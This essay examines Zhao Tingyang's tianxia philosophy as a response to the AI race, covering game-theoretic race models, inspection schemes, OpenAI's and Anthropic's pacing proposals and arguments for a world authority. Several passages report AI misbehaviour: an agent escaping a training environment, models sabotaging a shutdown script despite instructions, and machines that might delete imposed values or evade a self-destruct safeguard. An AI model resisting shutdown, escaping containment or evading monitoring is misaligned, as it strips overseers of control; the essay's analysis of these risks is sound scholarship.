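Each side now does better to race if the other races and to hold back if the other holds back, so racing is no longer a dominant strategy. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after an example from Rousseau that Müller used in Berlin. Each hunter can catch a hare alone, but they can catch a stag only if everyone keeps to the plan.

If the other side restrains with probability p, restraint is worth 8p on average and racing is worth 7p + (1 − p), or 1 + 6p. Restraint is better only if p is above one half. This is an assurance problem, because both sides want the same outcome but each needs to know that the other will keep to it.

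A state that prepares for the worst will still race, since the worst result of racing is 1 and the worst result of restraint is 0. Risk aversion alone therefore leads to the opposite of what Zhao wants. The choice here depends on a question Gosepath had asked him, whether rational deliberation starts from the point of view of the individual or of a collective agent. Someone choosing one policy for both sides would compare 8 each with 1 each and choose restraint. A government deciding only for itself can't choose on that basis, because it doesn't control the other side's decision.

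A higher charge would strengthen Zhao's case. Racing dominates if the charge is below 2, and restraint dominates if it is above 4. Between those values, the outcome depends on trust. Zhao could reasonably say that an accident with superintelligent AI warrants a charge far above 4.

However, the charge works this way only if it falls on the side that races. Suppose instead that racing by either side exposes both to the same loss of 3. A side that restrains while its rival races then gets −3, and restraint is the better choice only if p is above 0.8. Against a rival that races, racing is better by 4, as it was without accidents. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the extreme case, a winner-takes-all race in which the catastrophe enters every player's payoff identically. The catastrophe therefore cancels out of the decision, and the players race as if there were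 no danger, however large it is. In the illustrative game the cancellation is only partial, because the accident is avoided if both sides restrain.

The two sides may also disagree about the charge. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues that defining AI risk has itself become a field of international competition. One example is American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models", which presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. If one side puts the charge at 3 and knows that its rival puts it at 1, it should expect the rival to race, and so it should race too. Dong doesn't rule out cooperation but prefers several competing models of governance to one global framework, which is nearly the opposite of Zhao's remedy.

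### What would keep restraint stable?

Müller raised the assurance problem with Zhao. She accepted that Confucian improvement promises good results, but said it works only if everyone is confident that the others will follow it. She asked whether that confidence would come from a central power that punishes defectors, from altruism, or from some mechanism that leads people to cooperate without being forced.

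Zhao answered that stable rules come from mature customs or strong authority, and that modern societies have weakened the customs. He trusts neither rulers nor voters to fill the gap, and hopes for an institutional arrangement built on his principles and on smart democracy. He said he didn't have enough wisdom to offer a concrete strategy for implementation, so his answer doesn't change the probability p. Elsewhere, though, he argues for a world authority, which could change the payoffs by punishing those who race.

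Pfannkuche doubted that relational rationality was needed. He cited the philosopher David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defends "constrained maximization". A constrained maximizer keeps agreements with people who are likely to keep them too, because anyone with a reputation for cheating loses the chance to cooperate. If this strategy benefits those who follow it, ordinary self-interest is enough for cooperation.

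Repeating the game shows how this could work. Suppose the two sides play the race without losses from accidents repeatedly, and each restrains itself until the other cheats, then races in every round after that. A side that cheats gains 2 in that round but loses 4 in every later round. Restraint is worthwhile as long as each side values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But if cheating takes four rounds to discover, that figure rises to about three-quarters. And if the winner of one round could dominate the loser permanently, there would be no later rounds in which to punish cheating.

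Gauthier also assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their intentions more accurately than by guessing. This may be true of neighbours in a small town, but it is much less true of an AI laboratory with guarded offices and unreleased models.

Zhao replied to Pfannkuche by contrasting individual and relational rationality with simple sums. Individual rationality can lead to mutual ruin (1 − 1 = 0), to a winner who takes everything (2 + 0 = 2), or to a fair division (1 + 1 = 2), which he thinks almost never happens. Relational rationality aims at 1 + 1 = 3, because a good relationship produces benefits that neither party could have alone. Full trust, for example, reduces the cost of doing business almost to zero. He described Chinese villages where neighbours helped build one another's houses and bring in one another's harvests without pay or a strict account of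 who benefited more.

The surplus is real, but it is already part of the prisoner's dilemma. The two sides get 16 in total if both show restraint, 10 if only one races, and 8 if both do. Each side can still do better for itself by racing while the other holds back. Zhao's villages are better evidence for Pfannkuche's view than for Zhao's, since villagers meet every day and can easily see who failed to turn up for the harvest. Zhao himself says that the custom has faded since the 1990s as capitalism spread.

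Gosepath's objection that lasting domination can be rational also leads to an uncomfortable result when one side is far ahead. Suppose mutual racing would give the leader 9 and its rival 1. Mutual restraint at 8 each is then no longer a Confucian improvement, because the leader would lose 1. Zhao's standard would allow the race to stop only if the weaker state compensated the stronger one, for example by transferring 2 to it, for final payoffs of 10 and 6.

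### What AI race models add

The best-known early model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses how much effort to put into safety. Cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning, which encourages the others to cut theirs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out the payoffs. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

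Enmity in this model is close to what Zhao calls hostility, and Armstrong and his co-authors found that more of it can increase the danger. Relational rationality would therefore make the race safer if it reduced enmity. Their other main result was that the danger grew as teams knew more about one another's capabilities, which weakens the hope that openness will solve the problem. One explanation is that a team has a stronger reason to cut corners on safety when it learns that a rival is close behind.

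Knowing how a rival behaves is different from knowing how capable it is. In the repeated race of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), companies that ignore safety move faster, but others may find them out, and then nobody adopts their products and they get nothing. In the illustrative game without accident costs, a one-in-five chance of exposure would cut a lone racer's expected payoff from 10 to 8, the same as for restraint. But the risk of exposure does little to stop a race that both sides have already joined, because a racer facing another racer still expects 3.2, compared with 0 for restraint.

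Models from 2026 confirm that races have a broad middle range where expectations decide the outcome. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one such race, in which a company advances 1 step per round if it is safe and 1.5 if it is not. Unsafe development earns more in every round but later puts the company itself at growing risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out the equilibria of a race of this type, which are pairs of strategies that neither company would abandon alone. Two companies that are always safe earn 59 each, while a safe company facing an unsafe one earns only 5.4. A company that is always unsafe earns 121.6 against a safe one and 68 against another unsafe one, with both figures multiplied by its chance of avoiding ruin.

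Safety can therefore be an equilibrium only if the risk of ruin is at least 51.5%, which reduces 121.6 to 59. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is above 92.1%, which reduces 68 to 5.4. Between these figures, two companies could settle into either safety or racing. Even with an 80% chance of destroying itself, a company could be right to race if it expects its rival to race. This calculation leaves out companies that respond to their rivals' earlier choices. Such responses would make cooperation easier.

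*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies the question that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised in September 2026 when he called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. The model has the same middle range, in which the hazard is intermediate and both racing and pacing are equilibria. When the hazard is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing isn't. Faster progress in safety research favours pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Drew Fudenberg and Koh with the same general structure, in which pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide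 their capabilities.

These results give Zhao's theory a limited role. In the middle range, mutual restraint is an equilibrium that both sides prefer, so a shared way of thinking about coexistence could help them settle on it. Below that range, a shared way of thinking isn't enough unless it changes the payoffs, and above that range, self-interest is enough to produce restraint.

### Verification in place of trust

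When the two sides have little trust in each other, they can pay for inspection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that must each decide, between public reviews, whether to pause their AI programmes or secretly advance. Without monitoring, advancing strictly dominates pausing. One government can propose a level of monitoring, and if the other refuses it, both race. Monitoring is costly, and the most either government will pay is the difference between its payoffs from mutual restraint and mutual racing, which is 8 − 4 = 4 in the illustrative race.

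Suppose inspectors catch a secret racer with probability d, early enough for the other side to start racing too, so that both end up with 4. Cheating on a restrained rival is then worth 10 − 6d, and it stops being the better choice once d is above one third, before counting the cost of the inspectors. Racing together remains an equilibrium, but inspection reduces the trust that restraint requires. If d is one half, restraint is the better choice when the other side is more than 67% likely to restrain. If d is 90%, that threshold falls to about 11%. Inspection at that level also improves the worst case for a side that restrains, from 0 to an expected 3.6. A cautious government would still slightly prefer the 4 from racing, but a modest accident risk would be enough to close the gap.

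Catching cheating late deters it much less than catching it early. *Agreements Have a Clock* notes that if governments discount the future, or if a catastrophe could happen before the cheating is found, a government caught late loses less, so deterrence needs more monitoring.

Another approach is to reduce what a state gains by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers mechanisms in AI chips that could check whether their owners are following agreed rules. Its central question is which kind of agreement would least improve the first defector's chance of winning. The paper argues that an agreement that lets states keep working under verification is probably more stable, even though a state could leave it suddenly, because a defector would find it hard to build a large lead. This holds only if nobody has compromised the chips.

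Simulations with human players give some idea of how such agreements might work in practice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players represent governments and AI companies. The game's three lead facilitators reported that cooperation was hard and usually happened only when governments intervened. Even when players had agreed to slow down, trust was difficult and deception was common. Companies tended to stress safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. These findings rest on the facilitators' recollections, and players with nothing at stake may well lie more freely than governments.

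One of their lessons supports Zhao, though. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often requires agreements that guarantee the autonomy of states with opposing ideologies, which is roughly what Zhao means by compatibility. A government that expects a rival to use AI to overthrow it has little reason to let the rival win or to believe that the rival's restraint will last.

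### The OpenAI proposal and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026, the AI company OpenAI proposed limits that would need this kind of assurance. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits on AI capability and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

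OpenAI's case for shared limits is that, as in the illustrative race, a cautious laboratory falls behind without them. The company had already paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, and said that it did so "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories keep to it, or what would happen to a laboratory that didn't.

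The measure is also in dispute. Pachocki proposed basing the limits partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. A lower score is better, and researchers often use an equivalent figure called pretraining loss. After pretraining, developers improve the model through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives feedback. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

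One problem with limiting loss is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks that a laboratory could easily make its loss look worse without weakening its model.

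The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's related worry that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. It finds that, at a fixed perplexity, models with downloadable weights improved about 52% as fast as the best such models did overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov regards as far from certain, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

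A laboratory could keep to the perplexity limit and still be racing. The limit would do little to raise d, the chance of catching a cheat in the game, because it wouldn't measure much of what the cheat was doing. Kaplan would therefore also track each model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would cover more of the race, but outsiders would have to trust the laboratories to report them honestly.

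Anthropic has a partial answer to that. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. This could help competitors believe that Anthropic is restraining itself, but it doesn't help Anthropic believe the same of them.

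Publishing capability figures carries the risk that Armstrong and his co-authors identified, because it tells rivals how close they are. Pachocki acknowledged this, writing that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

OpenAI's pause and the two companies' disclosures resemble relational rationality more than anything in the formal models does, because each company gave up some advantage to make cooperation more likely. But the pause was not a Confucian improvement, since OpenAI says it lost something by pausing while its competitors could carry on. If such steps persuade other laboratories to follow, the strict rule would have forbidden what made a joint improvement possible. If they don't, the companies that took them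 will have moved closer to the payoff of 0.

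## Zhao's argument that AI needs a world authority

An authority above rival laboratories and governments might give them the assurance they need to stop racing. Zhao has written far more about the danger of AI than about such an authority, so his case for one depends on combining his essays on AI with his political theory.

In the 2018 essay that Ding presented, Zhao's more immediate worries than superintelligence include unemployment, AI weapons, a paradox about self-driving cars, and people's alienation from one another. Zhao also wrote a chapter for a book, edited by Bing Song, in which 17 thinkers from China discussed AI. The book came out of workshops for philosophers and AI scientists that began in late 2017, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2020). Warp, Weft, and Way's *New Book* gives the English title of Zhao's chapter as "The Uncertain Gamble of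 Infinite Technological Progress". Zhao's own book on AI followed in 2022. Its English edition, *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (2027), includes three essays from "the ChatGPT era", whose titles refer to knowledge, consciousness and a "new enlightenment".

Zhao expects new jobs to replace most of the lost ones, as they did after earlier technological revolutions. He worries more about what happens when machines meet every need and people no longer have much use for one another. He also fears a fight over the benefits. Power and status lose their value if everybody has them, and he thinks longer life and higher intelligence could too. A small class might keep these upgrades for itself, and the hopeless majority might prefer mutual destruction. Zhao thinks such a war could come before any machine takes over.

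Many other Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than Zhao. Song reports in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that many don't expect machines to become more intelligent than people. She adds that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism never placed humans at the top of the universe, so a superior being would be less of a shock to people who think in these traditions. Daoist teaching has many immortals, and AI could be one more kind of super-being.

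### Why Zhao fears a self-conscious machine

Zhao (2019) argues in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* that the danger is a machine that can reflect on its own system and remake it under new rules. He doesn't think that high ability makes AI dangerous, since every useful machine outperforms people at something.

His argument starts from the Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, which follows rules that somebody has given it. Such a machine can work out the ten-thousandth digit of pi, but if we ask for the last digit, Zhao says, it will go on calculating forever, whereas a person will see that the question cannot be answered and drop it. People can step outside a set of rules partly because human language can describe anything, including itself. We can use English to write an English dictionary or argue about English grammar.

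Zhao thinks a machine with its own equally powerful language could do the same with programs. It could reinterpret and redefine every program system, according to Zhou's *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*. Zhao calls such a machine a "super-Turing machine". It would have free will and could change its own programs and society's norms to suit its needs.

He also rejects the usual remedy of teaching the machine human values. People disagree about values, so the machine would have to favor some people's values over others'. A superintelligence would also have no reason to keep a code that served only humans, and Zhao expects it to delete the code like a virus. He would prefer an AI with no desires or values. In the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, the gods still feared the Monkey King after imprisoning him under a mountain, and he stopped being a threat only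 when he became a Buddha.

The example of pi is outdated, since current chatbots can explain that pi has no last digit. They can also discuss the grammar of the language they are using, and they can write and revise programs, including ones for training other models. Zhao expected much of this only from a self-conscious machine. Either current systems are already self-conscious, or a machine can rework rules without self-consciousness. The second seems more likely, and if so, the danger may not depend on consciousness either.

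Two other Chinese philosophers have questioned the role of consciousness. In an article on the mind of AI and its limits, Qin Zizhong objects that Zhao defines human self-consciousness without showing how a machine would acquire it or how anyone could test for it. Qin proposes a test based on whether a system's values form a connected and consistent ranking. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Lacks Consciousness*, Zhai (2026) argues that consciousness depends on subjective experience and a biological brain, so AI will remain a tool.

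Even if Zhai is right, a tool can do great harm when it pursues a goal that nobody can correct. A trading program told to maximize profit could corner the grain market even if it had no feelings. Dafoe, in *AI Governance*, compares the control of AI to the older problem of controlling corporations, armies and political parties. The danger of a military coup, for example, doesn't depend on whether the army is conscious.

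Zhao's hope for a mind without preferences has a similar difficulty. An assistant that didn't favour correct answers over incorrect ones would be useless, so developers have to give it some aims. His argument works better if it relies on the possibility that AI might act on aims that people didn't intend and can't change. One such system could endanger everybody if it were powerful enough. Most researchers who worry about superintelligence believe something close to this.

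Zhao may be starting to see a conscious machine as more than a threat. In his 2024 interview, he said the political questions of the future include how people and AI will cooperate and whether they can develop a "trans-subjectivity", a standpoint that belongs to neither side alone. If a conscious machine can be a partner, the principle of "no outside" might eventually have to include it.

### Energy and a self-destruct mechanism

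In the 2018 essay, Zhao set out baseline safety conditions for superintelligence. Ding lists three:

1. Energy should be so plentiful that people and the machine never compete for resources.
2. The machine should contain a kind of bomb that destroys it if it tries to modify its own programming.
3. The world should have a new kind of politics, the tianxia system.

Plentiful energy would remove one reason for conflict. But a system with an open-ended goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible, could always use more power, and it would still have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Large AI systems also need a great deal of electricity, so cheap fusion could speed up the development that Zhao fears if it arrived before the other safeguards.

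Safety researchers have studied a milder version of the self-destruct mechanism, in which a machine lets people switch it off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues explained why such a machine is hard to design. A machine usually can't achieve its goal after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. If its designers reward it for being switched off, it has a reason to provoke them into doing so. In 2025, the research group Palisade found that some OpenAI models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of tasks, occasionally even after the researchers told them to allow the shutdown.

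Developers change their models all the time and increasingly use AI to help, so the trigger for Zhao's bomb would have to distinguish forbidden self-modification from routine development. The bomb would also have to reach every copy of the system, including any that had escaped. And if a superintelligence would delete an inconvenient ethical code, Zhao needs to explain why it wouldn't remove the bomb too. His best answer is that any attempt to remove the bomb would set it off, but this works only if the machine can't evade detection.

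A mechanism like this could still be worth having as one safeguard among several. Its remaining weakness is political, because a developer in a hurry could leave it out, and one unprotected superintelligence might be enough for a disaster. So somebody has to be able to require safeguards everywhere, and Zhao gives that role to the tianxia system.

### Other arguments for the same conclusion

Researchers on existential risk have reached similar conclusions without Zhao's premises about consciousness or coexistence. In 2006 Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine in charge of everything would all be singletons. Zhao's system would be one only if it had final authority over the strongest states,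 and his description of a network without a centre leaves unclear whether it would.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn many good balls and some mixed ones, but it might draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials, a few angry people could destroy many cities. Bostrom argued that the world could survive some black balls only with much stronger global governance and much more effective policing of individuals. He illustrated the policing with a device, fitted with cameras and microphones, that everyone would wear, and he acknowledged that such powers could help a tyrant.

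Zhao's proposal covers global governance but leaves policing to states. That might be enough if only a few companies with huge data centres could build dangerous AI, but not if a small group could build it on ordinary computers, because the world authority would then depend on every state's police, including the least capable, to stop such groups.

Dafoe starts from competition, pointing out that competitors may sacrifice anything that conflicts with winning, including safety, privacy and equality. Over a long enough time, ungoverned competition could pull humanity towards whatever competes best, whether or not it is good for anyone. Dafoe thinks that strong global institutions may ultimately be necessary to avoid the worst risks of great-power rivalry, but says that building them would be an unprecedented challenge. Governments have unequal interests and the technology changes quickly, so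 even states that want an agreement may fail to reach one.

*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) connects world governance to how long humanity will last. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, the risk of human extinction is unusually high now but will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at about one in six. If that risk never fell, the chance of getting through ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, about 16%.

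Jebari and Adler think that a world system of governance could lower the risk from AI. It would make war between great powers less likely and reduce the rivalry that leads them to develop dangerous technology carelessly. It would also make cooperation easier, for instance by imposing sanctions on countries that refuse to do their share.

One of their examples is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which accidentally released anthrax in 1979. The case supports Zhao's argument even more than they indicate, because the Soviet Union had already joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided no inspectors. A treaty between states had therefore failed, though this shows the need for inspection more clearly than the need for a world authority.

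However, Jebari and Adler make part of their conclusion true by definition. They define a world system of governance as a set of institutions that would significantly reduce the risk of war and greatly facilitate cooperation. Such institutions would almost certainly make extinction less likely, but an actual world authority might not have these effects. They also focus on extinction, so a permanent world tyranny would support their argument as long as it kept people alive, although Bostrom and many others would regard it as an existential catastrophe too.

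The claim that only a tianxia system can manage technological risk could also be wrong in the same way as an earlier prediction about nuclear weapons. Jebari and Adler cite James Burnham, who argued in 1947 that these weapons would undoubtedly lead either to the destruction of civilization or to a world empire with a monopoly on them. Neither has happened in nearly eighty years. Luck may partly explain this, but deterrence and treaties have also done more than Burnham expected.

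### A world layer above the states

In the Berlin debate, Zhao and colleagues discussed how to divide responsibilities between a world layer of government and the existing states beneath it. The world layer would deal with peace, conflicts between civilizations, nuclear weapons, climate change, energy, AI, genetic technology, the internet, global finance, and questions of rights and duties. States would keep the final say over their domestic affairs. A world constitution would establish this arrangement. Zhao understands a constitution as a contract that everyone makes with the government and with everyone else.

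Zhao told his Russian interviewer that, in addition to its constitution, the system would require a common currency and a single world tax rate, though a lower rate than the economist Thomas Piketty has in mind. He also expects the political systems of individual countries to change considerably.

The division between the layers is unclear for AI, which is both a world problem and a domestic one. A company that trains a system able to design new viruses endangers everyone, so it clearly belongs in the world layer, while a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays does not. A government that uses AI to monitor its own citizens is harder to place, because policing is traditionally a domestic affair but Zhao assigns both AI and human rights to the world layer. In a federation, a court would usually settle such a dispute. But a world court that could decide the limits of its own authority would be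 very powerful, and governments would have good reason to worry about it.

A narrower list might solve much of this. The world layer could cover only AI systems above a set level of capability, just as nuclear inspectors track specific materials such as uranium and plutonium. Governments would then know roughly what they were giving up. Someone would still have to update the threshold as smaller systems became more capable.

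Zhao faults the United Nations for having no more power than its member states, so his own system must be able to overrule the strongest of them. If the United States or China refused to stop a dangerous training run, the world authority would need to control something that country couldn't do without, such as advanced chips, or be able to use force. Zhao's constitutional principles describe what the authority should aim for, but they don't give it either of these powers.

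### Smart democracy and its experts

Zhao presented smart democracy in Berlin as the way such a system could make decisions. He took the idea from Jizi, a statesman who advised the founders of the Zhou dynasty. Jizi's scheme had five votes. The ruler, the ministers and the common people had one vote each, and two forms of divination provided the others. Zhao and colleagues give roughly these rules:

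- If all five votes agree, the proposal is the best choice.
- If both divinations support a proposal, it is reasonable under certain conditions even with only one of the three human votes.
- If one divination opposes it, then even with all three human votes it is suitable only for controllable matters at home and not for risky ventures abroad.
- If both divinations oppose it, it must not go ahead, even with all three human votes.

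A proposal can pass with one human vote and both divinations, but a proposal with all three human votes fails if both divinations are against it. Each has three votes to two in its favor, so this is not majority rule. Zhao argues that people at the time regarded divination as reliable knowledge, much as we regard science, so he replaces it with experts.

In the modern version, the public, a committee of scientists and a committee of humanities scholars each vote. The public goes first and chooses the options it wants. Zhao would count votes against an option as well as votes for it, and rank the options by the difference. Suppose 55% of voters support a complete pause in AI development and 40% oppose it, while 45% support a licensing system and 10% oppose it. The pause has more supporters, but its net vote is only 15 points, compared with 35 for licensing. The method favours proposals that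 few people strongly dislike, which fits the theory's aim of reducing hostility.

The committees then approve or veto what the public has chosen. If both approve, the proposal passes by three votes to none, and if both object, it fails by two to one. If they split, the proposal would pass by two to one on a simple count, but Jizi's rule would allow it only at home. That limit can't apply in a world system, which has no outside. A sensible replacement might be to let a split decision go ahead only if the world could later reverse it. Releasing a powerful AI model for anyone to download would fail this test, since nobody can recall all the copies.

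Zhao says the committee members should be respected scientists and scholars who are free from government and party control. He doesn't say who would pick them. If governments do it, they will probably choose people who agree with them. If the public does it, the experts will depend on the opinions they are supposed to correct. Existing members could choose their successors, as many academies do, but a mistaken consensus could then last for decades. AI adds another difficulty because many of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them. In the 2024 interview, Zhao mentioned only a scientific committee and called the scheme a form of democracy combined with elitism.

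The separation between what is desirable and what is feasible also fails for dangerous technologies. Suppose scientists agree that a new AI system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a good chance of curing several diseases. They know more than the public about whether 1% is the right figure, but whether the cures are worth that risk is a question about values, which scientific training doesn't qualify them to answer for everyone. The humanities committee might help, but its members would probably disagree as much as the public does.

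A veto also works only against a proposal. If companies may build any AI system that the world hasn't banned, the expert committees can do nothing until the public votes for a ban. The veto could even make things worse, because the committees could use it to block the ban. Smart democracy would restrain AI much better if companies needed permission before building the most powerful systems, because the public would have to vote for each system and the committees could still veto it. Zhao doesn't specify which rule would apply.

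In the public's vote, the rest of the world could easily outvote the United States and China on AI, since the two countries have only about a fifth of the world's people. That may be fair, because everyone shares the danger, but the countries with the most advanced AI would have to accept decisions made largely by people who don't have it.

### Companies and a new despotism

In Berlin, Neuhäuser noticed that corporations were missing from Zhao's book, and he couldn't find a place for them in Zhao's sequence of family, state and world. He considered them among the most powerful actors of our time and said they make up more than two-thirds of the world's 200 largest economic entities. They also seem to be the opposite of what a tianxia system requires, since they are designed to pursue their own interests in competition with others. Neuhäuser asked how the system could come about if corporations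 resisted it, and whether it would allow them to exist.

Zhao replied that the question was especially important and that he was ashamed not to have studied corporations. Zhao and colleagues record only his general expectation that future societies will mix elements of capitalism, socialism and other systems. The concession matters much more now than in 2019, because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most advanced AI. Zhou reports that the 2022 book connects the tianxia system with the need to control capital and power, so Zhao does see the problem. But he hasn't explained whether the world layer would regulate companies directly or tell states to do it.

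The principle of "no outside" would partly help, because a company that dislikes one country's safety rules could no longer threaten to move to another if the same rules applied everywhere. However, the world layer would also become the only regulator that AI companies needed to influence, whereas today a company that wins over one government still has to deal with the others.

Zhao warned Neuhäuser of something worse than lobbying, saying he could hear the footsteps of "a new despotism" (translated) that would rule through technology. In his writing on AI, he imagines a class of people with greatly extended lives and enhanced intelligence who never give up power and use technology to stop anyone else from joining them. Ordinary people might feel free in their daily lives but have no influence over anything important.

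Zhao treats this danger as a reason for a tianxia system, because he thinks politics has fallen behind technology. But the danger also counts against the system, since a world authority strong enough to stop any dangerous AI project would attract anyone who wanted to become a despot. Dafoe lists surveillance, improved lie detection and autonomous weapons among the technologies that could make totalitarian rule more durable. People have sometimes escaped tyrannies by fleeing abroad, or defeated them with help from other countries, but neither would be possible under a tyranny that controlled the whole world.

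The political scientist Daniel Deudney has suggested a design that takes more account of this problem. As Jebari and Adler explain it, he would have states slow down and separate their most destructive weapons instead of concentrating all the means of violence in a world state. Several independent authorities would have to agree before any of these weapons could be used. Under this design, nobody could start a nuclear war alone or take over the world by capturing a single office.

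A similar arrangement for AI might require separate bodies to approve a very powerful model's chips, electricity and release. This would fit Zhao's idea of a network without a centre better than a single world government would. It would also be slower, and the bodies could block useful systems as well as dangerous ones. But it makes a vague part of his theory more concrete.

### Which has to come first?

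Even a well-designed authority would have to be established in time to make superintelligence safe. Zhao told Neuhäuser that the material conditions for a tianxia system probably include the internet, AI, quantum technology, controlled fusion and a world currency, perhaps a digital one. Yet he also treats the tianxia system as a condition for safe superintelligence. If the system needs the same AI it is supposed to make safe, that AI would have to be developed before the system could make it safe.

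Zhao can avoid this problem because he separates powerful AI from self-conscious AI. A world government might use ordinary AI to translate between hundreds of languages, detect tax evasion or monitor data centres, and none of these tasks requires self-consciousness. The world could therefore develop ordinary AI, use it to build the tianxia system, and only then decide whether anyone may create a superintelligence.

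This plan requires a period in which AI is good enough to help run the world but not yet able to threaten it, and people must be able to tell when that period is about to end. Qin's objection is especially damaging here, because nobody could tell without a test for self-consciousness. If AI can be dangerous without self-consciousness, the period may be much shorter than Zhao assumes, or may already be ending.

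The likely dates don't match either. Alexander Wendt, who argues that a world state is inevitable, guesses that it will take about 200 years. Jebari and Adler think a looser world system could emerge within one or two centuries. Machine learning researchers in a survey that Dafoe cites thought broadly human-level AI would more likely than not arrive by 2060. The survey predates ChatGPT, and many experts have since moved their estimates earlier. Fusion power may take decades to become cheap, even if everything goes well.

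In the meantime, Zhao's philosophy does forbid developing any technology capable of destroying humanity. His argument draws on *shengsheng*, an idea from the ancient *Book of Changes* that he interprets as the continuation and flourishing of life. But a rule against building superintelligence needs someone to enforce it, and the authority Zhao has in mind doesn't exist yet.

Until it does, only states and companies can put the rule into practice. The leading AI powers could agree to inspect one another's largest data centres and ban a few specific kinds of system without first agreeing on a world constitution or a common currency. Zhao would probably see this as more of the international politics he considers ineffective. However, such an agreement could be ready much sooner than fusion, and if it worked, it might give governments some of the trust they would need before accepting a higher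 authority.

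## Tianxia compared with Kant, cosmopolitanism and the world state

Zhao says in *Berlin debates* that he trusted Kant's theory of peace for a long time, until he decided that it couldn't answer Samuel Huntington. Huntington, an American political scientist, predicted in the 1990s that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilizations. Tianxia is partly Zhao's attempt to do better than Kant. Kant, the cosmopolitans who followed him and theorists of a world state worked on the same problem, and most of them are more specific than Zhao about who may force whom to do what.

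### Kant's three conditions

Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay in the form of a treaty, begins with six articles that would remove common causes of war. For example, they would phase out standing armies and stop rulers from buying or inheriting other countries. Three "definitive" articles then set out what a lasting peace requires.

The first is that every state should be a republic. Kant meant a state in which citizens are free and equal under a common law, representatives make that law, and a separate executive carries it out. He expected republics to be cautious about war because it requires the consent of the citizens, who would have to fight it, pay for it and repair the damage. He thought a despot could go to war more easily because he would not have to give up any of his own pleasures, such as banquets and hunting.

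The second article calls for a federation of free states, a league that would protect each member's freedom but have no power over any of them. Kant knew that such a league was weak. He wrote that the rational course was for states to give up their lawless freedom, as individuals do, and form a state of nations that would eventually include everyone. Since states don't want that, he settled for a league that might break down at any time.

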